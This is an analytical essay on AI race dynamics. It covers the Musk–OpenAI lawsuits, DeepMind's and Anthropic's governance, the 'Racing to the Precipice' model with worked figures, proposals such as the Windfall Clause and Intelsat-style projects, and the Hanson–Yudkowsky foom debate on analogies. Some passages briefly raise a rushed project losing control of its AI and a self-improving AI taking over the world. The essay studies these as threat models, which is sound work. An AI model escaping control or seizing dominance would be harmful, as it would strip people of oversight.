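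No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public. Whether Musk sued in time depended partly on OpenAI's profit caps. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that Musk said the breach wasn't complete until 2023, when he claims a $10 billion investment by Microsoft made OpenAI remove the caps.

Musk and his company xAI also accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging investors from funding rivals. Those claims were still pending in August, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and the judge had appointed a mediator. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that she had expressed doubts about the claims, and quotes her as saying there is "a lot of competition in this particular industry". That competition was helping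 OpenAI in court, although the company was founded out of fear that AI would have a single winner.

In a separate Texas case, Musk's companies say that the use of ChatGPT in Apple's iPhone software shut out their own chatbot. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple settled in September and that OpenAI faces trial on 15 March 2027. OpenAI denies that the arrangement is exclusive. The dispute resembles the one over Google's default deals more than anything in the Charter.

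### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders tried to use a contract to settle who would control AGI. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to put any AGI they built under an ethics board, according to a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in *1843*, a magazine from the Economist. Google never published the board's membership. The founders then negotiated for years for more independence. In 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks. She wrote that the founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

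DeepMind had some of the world's best researchers, but Google owned the company and paid for its salaries and computers. In Teece's terms, Google had the complementary assets, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They later created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but can choose a majority of its board. The trust does not limit the company's profits, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

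Anthropic used the idea of a single winner to raise money. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company had told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. So far, the lead has kept changing hands.

Anthropic's safety policy also now depends on the race. In 2023, it promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for the models it was building. It replaced that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

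OpenAI would stop racing under its Charter if a careful rival was about to win, while Anthropic would pause under its new policy only if it was well ahead. When several companies are close together, as they were throughout 2026, it's quite possible that neither condition holds.

### Racing to the precipice

A close race is also the most dangerous kind in a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, first appeared in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, which here is a random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so

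score = skill − safety,

and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everybody gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds somebody else winning. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's skill is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win (a 50% chance of something worth 0.5). To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking but the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead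 in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Extra rivals make this worse because they tend to reduce the leader's margin. With two teams, the best is on average 0.33 ahead of the next, and with five only 0.17. The table gives the average risk of disaster that the model implies:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
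| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill must give up a lot of safety for only a somewhat better chance of winning, but if it knows that a rival is just ahead, a small cut in safety may be enough to win. The paper concludes that knowledge increases the danger, which holds in every row of the table when the comparison is with complete ignorance. But when enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's skill run a lower risk than teams that know only their own. This order changes with how much skill matters. If skill can range from 0 to 4, the risk for two teams with enmity of 0.5 is 0% when they know nothing about skill, about 5% when each knows only its own, and about 12% when they know everyone's. The model is therefore not a general argument for secrecy.

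The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which is the main point in dispute, so it can show what follows from that belief but can't support it. It treats every precaution as a delay, but a company selling to banks and hospitals may win customers by being careful, as Waymo did with self-driving cars.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. A government that hears a rival is racing may feel it has to join, and people who want slower progress or shared safety work can look naive or disloyal. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project for the common good.

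The atomic bomb is an uncomfortable precedent. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

Several AI companies began because their founders wanted a safer leader in the race. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each new company also added a team to the race. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model, although it also makes a single permanent winner less likely.

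Still, a true warning can do harm. If the first state to build advanced AI could dominate the others, governments would probably work that out without researchers telling them, so the researchers' silence would only delay the race.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premise that the first superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, but argue that racing to build it would be a mistake. The prospect of that advantage gives rival states a strong reason to attack before the superintelligence is finished. A rushed project is also more likely to lose control of its AI. And if the project succeeds, a few people will hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

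They therefore see a trust dilemma where others see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing pays whatever the other side does. Invented payoffs for one country make the difference clear:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the other country will also hold back is above 50%. Inspections that raise each country's confidence in the other's restraint from 40% to 60% could therefore end the race without changing anybody's goals. But if a government values winning alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other country does, and trust no longer helps. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on leaders believing that a victory would be dangerous for the winner too.

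### Alternatives to ordinary ownership

If one developer might win everything, its rivals, its customers and the rest of the world have reason to agree on terms before anyone knows who the winner will be. Some proposals would divide the gains, and others would change who builds the technology or how fast.

#### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. The threshold would be a share of world output, so the promise would cost an ordinary successful company nothing. For example, a company might owe 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company that made $2 trillion would pay $160 billion. In the race model, this lowers enmity because each team gets something if another wins.

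The main difficulty is making the winner pay. OpenAI's cap was a similar promise. Investors had signed it, a nonprofit controlled the company, and the mission legally came first. OpenAI still replaced the cap before anyone is known to have reached the 100-fold limit. A company with a trillion-dollar profit would be better placed to renegotiate, and it could also reinvest everything and report hardly any profit.

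#### Public wealth funds

A state could instead own part of the companies from the start. Alaska has put some of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large American companies give a fund for all adult citizens shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept the shares, it would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years.

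A fund of this kind doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, and it would share in gains that never appear as profit. But Altman's version would pay only Americans, while AI could reduce incomes everywhere. His fund would also make the government and voters richer whenever a dominant company grew, which might weaken their interest in restraining that company.

#### A joint project like Intelsat

Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill suggested in a 2025 paper for Forethought that a group of countries could build AGI together, on the model of Intelsat. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, and the American share was 61% at first, but a 1971 agreement limited any one member to 40%. A joint AGI project would replace several racing teams with one, and no single state or company would control the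 result.

The United States accepted partners in Intelsat partly because a satellite link needs a ground station at the other end. It has a similar reason to accept partners in AI, because the best chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands. But satellites offered no prospect of world domination, and the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and built its own network. If China did the same with AI, the race would continue between two larger groups. Private companies also own today's models and would want compensation. Finally, a joint project would deliberately create the single winner that OpenAI's founders feared, and control of it would depend on the project's voting rules.

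#### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and then seeking worldwide cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns. The White House accord later that month dealt with controls and audits rather than speed.

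Pacing AI development would give safety work more time without changing ownership. Companies seem able to pause briefly without falling far behind. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios, and in October its best model was still one point from the top of the Artificial Analysis index. A long pause would need every serious competitor to join, including Chinese companies, and some way to detect secret training. Evaluators inside the companies could help detect it.

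Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product usually harm their customers. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to. AI companies could say that they were delaying a dangerous technology, not a remedy like pollution controls, but slower development would also let today's leaders spend less on the next model while they sold the current one. Congress could exempt such agreements, preferably with a public authority setting the pace, since the companies would otherwise decide how much competition they faced.

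## What can a comparison with past technologies establish?

Almost everyone who predicts how advanced AI will turn out argues from an earlier case. Narayanan and Kapoor use electric motors, Catalini uses a railway, and Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors. Because they mostly agree on the historical facts but reach opposite conclusions, much of their disagreement is about how to apply past cases to AI.

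### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from similarities between a known case and a new one, and concludes that the new case will share another feature of the known one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for making such inferences. Counting similarities doesn't work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But he had no evidence that any of these features made life possible on Earth.

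Extra similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But because cold makes life harder, the microbes are stronger support for life on ancient Mars.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good analogy. First, the known case must have a clear connection, such as a causal one, between the shared features and the outcome. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. An analogy fails if the cases differ in something the connection depends on, and Bartha calls such a difference a critical disanalogy.

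British courts reasoned in this way about careless manufacturers. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose bad repair made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than ginger beer is, but that resemblance was irrelevant to the reason for liability.

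Even a good analogy may only make an idea worth investigating. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its ability to melt metal. He thought pointed metal rods would probably attract lightning as they did electricity, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can yet do the equivalent experiment on advanced AI.

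The philosopher John Norton goes further than Bartha and argues that every good analogy rests on a specific fact that covers both cases. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from the patterns of light he saw there because shadows form in the same way on the Moon as on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Norton's account is little help when people disagree about whether the fact covers both cases. AI is such a case, because people disagree about whether the things that made most earlier technological leads fade would still operate.

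### Which past cases does AI belong with?

Forecasters often begin by asking how often something happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. But every case belongs to many classes. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis and asked how likely he was to reach 61. The answer depends on whether one looks at Englishmen of his age or at people with his disease. Men who belong to both groups form a more relevant class but a smaller one, and a class that matches him in every respect contains only him.

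Whether the first developer of advanced AI would be expected to keep its lead depends on the comparison. Few of the product pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied stayed ahead, and in each of the six Cold War technologies Bostrom examined, the second country caught up within five years. But if the origin of life is the right comparison, the first developer might keep its lead, since the descendants of the first successful replicator took over the planet and left no trace of any rival.

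The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past cases to use for comparison "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a writer who dismissed an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped the same event with earlier jumps in economic growth and concluded that another was likely.

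People can also choose cases to suit a conclusion. In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, who used to work at Google DeepMind, argues from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet that democracies can shape new technologies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of three books on technology and power, calls these "curious examples", partly because private interests now drive space exploration, and suggests limits on weapons of mass destruction as a better example of control. But those limits are also a success, and a fair sample would need failures as well, such as the campaign in the 1930s and 1940s to put aviation under international control.

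### Four comparisons

Bartha's conditions can't pick the right reference class, but they can show what each comparison depends on:

| Comparison | What people infer about AI | Cause of that outcome in the original case | Does AI share the cause? | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | It will take decades to change the economy | Factories had to reorganise before they gained much | Largely, in places such as hospitals and factories | AI could plan much of the reorganisation, and AI companies can use it in their own research at once |
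| Telephone | One company will get most of the customers | A telephone was worth more on a bigger network, and Bell refused to connect many rivals | Only weakly, because users of a model gain little directly from its other users | A customer can easily use several models |
| Atomic bomb | Governments can keep it to a few states | A bomb needs scarce fissile material from enormous plants | Partly, because training a frontier model takes many scarce chips | Companies sell and rent out chips commercially, and a thief can copy a finished model |
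| Industrial Revolution | The first country's lead will fade | Skilled workers took their knowledge abroad, and others copied the machines | Partly, through published research, distillation and staff who change employer | AI could do the leader's research, so fewer people would know its secrets |

The telephone comparison is the weakest of the four if it rests on network effects. But regulators also protected Bell's monopoly, and someone might cite that to argue that licensing rules could protect a few AI companies. That argument could succeed even though the one about network effects fails.

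The history of the atomic bomb can support opposite conclusions about how a technology spreads. The American monopoly was short, yet about 80 years after the first bomb only nine states have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, unlike most countries, could afford the plants needed to make them. How soon the nearest rival catches up is therefore a poor guide to how many others ever will, and the same could be true of AI.

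Some of the differences would help followers catch up and others would help the leader stay ahead, and we can't tell which effect is larger by adding up the rows.

### Hanson's argument from growth rates

The fullest debate over method took place on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast intelligence explosion in a single AI. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

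Hanson's reference class was events that permanently raised the growth rate of the whole human economy. He gave the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using population as the measure for the foraging era:

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | Not given |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

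If another jump of this size came, he wrote, the world economy would double in between a week and a month. He thought the most likely trigger was a machine that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. An improvement in one sector would be too small, because even free manufacturing equipment would affect less than a tenth of the American economy.

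Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives between three months and three weeks. Hanson's shorter range better fits a model in his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). That paper estimated that industrial growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and that each past jump had been more than 100-fold. Those numbers give a next doubling time of one to two and a half weeks.

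The paper used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, and most of the early ones are guesses about population. It also shows that the pattern predicts dates poorly. If the industrial era had contained as many doublings of output as the foraging or farming era, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

Other writers extrapolate from the same history differently. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* notes that the jumps in the growth rate shrank from 250-fold to 60-fold. If the next is 15-fold, the economy would double every year. *Phase transitions and AGI* questions whether industry was a separate jump, because European incomes had already been rising for centuries and the data may fit continuous acceleration. Assuming such acceleration, *Hyperbolic growth* projects ever shorter doublings, including a ten-year doubling ending in 2035 and a one-year doubling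 ending in 2043. Hanson had tested a simple curve of this kind and found that it fitted much worse than his separate eras and predicted infinite output in 2004.

#### Who gained from the earlier jumps?

Hanson thought each jump had shared its gains more equally than the last, because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. *Outside View of Singularity* argues that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next one, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

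Three events are very few to draw a trend from. The result also depends on who is being compared. Hanson accepts that Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders, and "moderate" is a poor description of what happened to the countries it colonised. His evidence is fairly good against one company or country leaving its closest rivals behind, but it gives countries far from the frontier no reason to think they would keep up.

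### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson also tested the idea of self-improvement by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company sells almost nothing and uses each improved tool to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

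He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in remarkable detail, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

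Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a good tool. The tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a company that kept everything to itself would miss most of those improvements.

Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". In his view, human science had never changed the brain that did the inventing. Engelbart's team got better computers but had to use them with the same brains, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would improve the system making the improvements.

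This is a real difference by Bartha's standard, because it concerns the cause of Engelbart's failure. But an AI would still need thousands of small improvements, and it would have to find them itself. How fast it could do so without millions of outside users is an empirical question. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a self-improving loop can be too weak to matter, but it is only one case.

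### Yudkowsky's reply: a new cause

Yudkowsky thought averages were the best guide when problems had similar causes and people tended to be too optimistic, as in estimating how long a building project will take. Engineers can calculate a result nobody has seen before when every part is precisely predictable, as with a moon rocket. For something really new, he would trace the causes and draw only loose conclusions where the evidence was lopsided, an approach he called the weak inside view.

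His main example was Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every year or two. Human engineers produced that trend. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky points out that if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, they would have ten million years of thinking time in ten ordinary years. Simply extending the old trend assumes that the engineers' speed doesn't matter.

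He made the same point with Socrates. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because it contains a poison that stops nerves from working muscles. The second reason would hold even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

Hanson answered that people who reason from causes can easily invent the wrong ones. He said economists had tested their ideas about growth on many real cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky mostly relied on ideas he had worked out himself. Hanson also compared Yudkowsky's theory with the past. As he understood it, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. The theory also seemed to credit writing with the rise of farming, although few early farmers could write. In *Foom Debate, Again* Hanson added that dozens of factors had come and gone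 over the last few million years, but growth had suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times. A new factor is therefore unlikely to have that effect, unless there is specific evidence that it will.

#### Where each argument is strong

Hanson is right that anyone who predicts an exceptional event should explain why so many other novelties had no such effect. He is also right to test a theory about causes on history before using it to predict the future. But he put the chance that his own pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half, and called the pattern a "useful if weak" starting point. A pattern that weak can't justify ignoring evidence about how AI research works.

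Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where AI replaces the people who produced the old trend. Nordhaus's averages, for example, come from an economy in which people did the research. The argument gives reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't establish how much faster or how soon. Nor does it imply a single winner, since several companies could speed up together. Eth and Davidson tried to estimate the speedup, but their range includes both an explosion and a slowdown.

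Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. They agreed that the feasible routes included programming intelligence by hand and copying a human brain into a computer, and Hanson expected brain copies to come first. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, using thousands of chips and billions of dollars. This is evidence against the idea that a small, unnoticed project would build advanced AI first, but much weaker evidence against a sudden acceleration inside one of today's large companies.

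### How analogies steer decisions

Governments use analogies to make decisions as well as forecasts. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. He found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy among President Johnson's advisers. Korea suggested that the United States could save the South, but also that China might enter the war if the Americans went too far. Khong argues that this helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually when he had both harsher and milder options.

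One official, George Ball, listed ways in which Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable local government and an open invasion to repel. In Bartha's terms these were possible critical disanalogies, but Ball failed to change the policy. Khong concluded that leaders tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance and keep them despite contrary evidence. Politicians may also use an analogy to sell a decision they have already made, but Khong argued against that explanation in this case because Johnson's advisers also relied on the Korean analogy in private, and it fitted the particular option they chose.

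An experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, published in 1981, avoids that problem because its participants had no decision to justify. He gave students an imaginary international crisis with small details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. Refugees fled in railway boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. The details had no bearing on what to do, yet students who read the boxcar version recommended a more forceful response. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War, so they seem not to have noticed the influence. One limitation is that students in a classroom face none of the pressures on a real government.

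Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, catalogued 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 report, *AI is Like…*. They range from descriptions of what AI is to views of how people should relate to it. Maas argues that the choice of analogy can influence which problems officials notice, which existing laws seem to apply and which institutions seem suitable. For example, comparing AI with a weapon suggests export controls and secrecy, while comparing it with electricity suggests wide access and training. He wants people to use analogies more deliberately rather than give them up, which would hardly be possible with a new technology.

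Analogies are common in debates about AI policy, but there is less direct evidence that they have changed it. When Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" or Sacks mocked a "DMV for AI", each had already decided roughly what he wanted. A useful test is whether a speaker would recommend the same policy if the comparison turned out to be wrong. If so, the analogy probably did not influence the recommendation.

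### "This time is different"

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff called their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* because investors had said this before so many of them. People now use the phrase to dismiss almost any claim that something is new, but past claims being wrong doesn't show that the next one is. The atomic bomb really was different from earlier explosives, and farming really was different from foraging.

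The phrase isn't an argument for anything either, because every technology differs from those before it. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 20 technologies whose supporters claimed they would break the usual pattern, one did. A new one then starts with a 5% chance. Its supporters' enthusiasm doesn't change that, since the other 19 had enthusiastic supporters too. Evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the chance to about 21%, and evidence that is 50 times as likely raises it to about 72%.

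Anyone arguing that AI will break the old pattern needs to name a difference that affects the pattern's cause, and to find evidence of it that earlier false alarms lacked. AI's power and investors' excitement about it don't distinguish it from railways. The evidence would be much stronger if AI systems did most of the research on their successors and each generation arrived sooner than the last without extra chips or people, because railways and electric motors never did anything similar.
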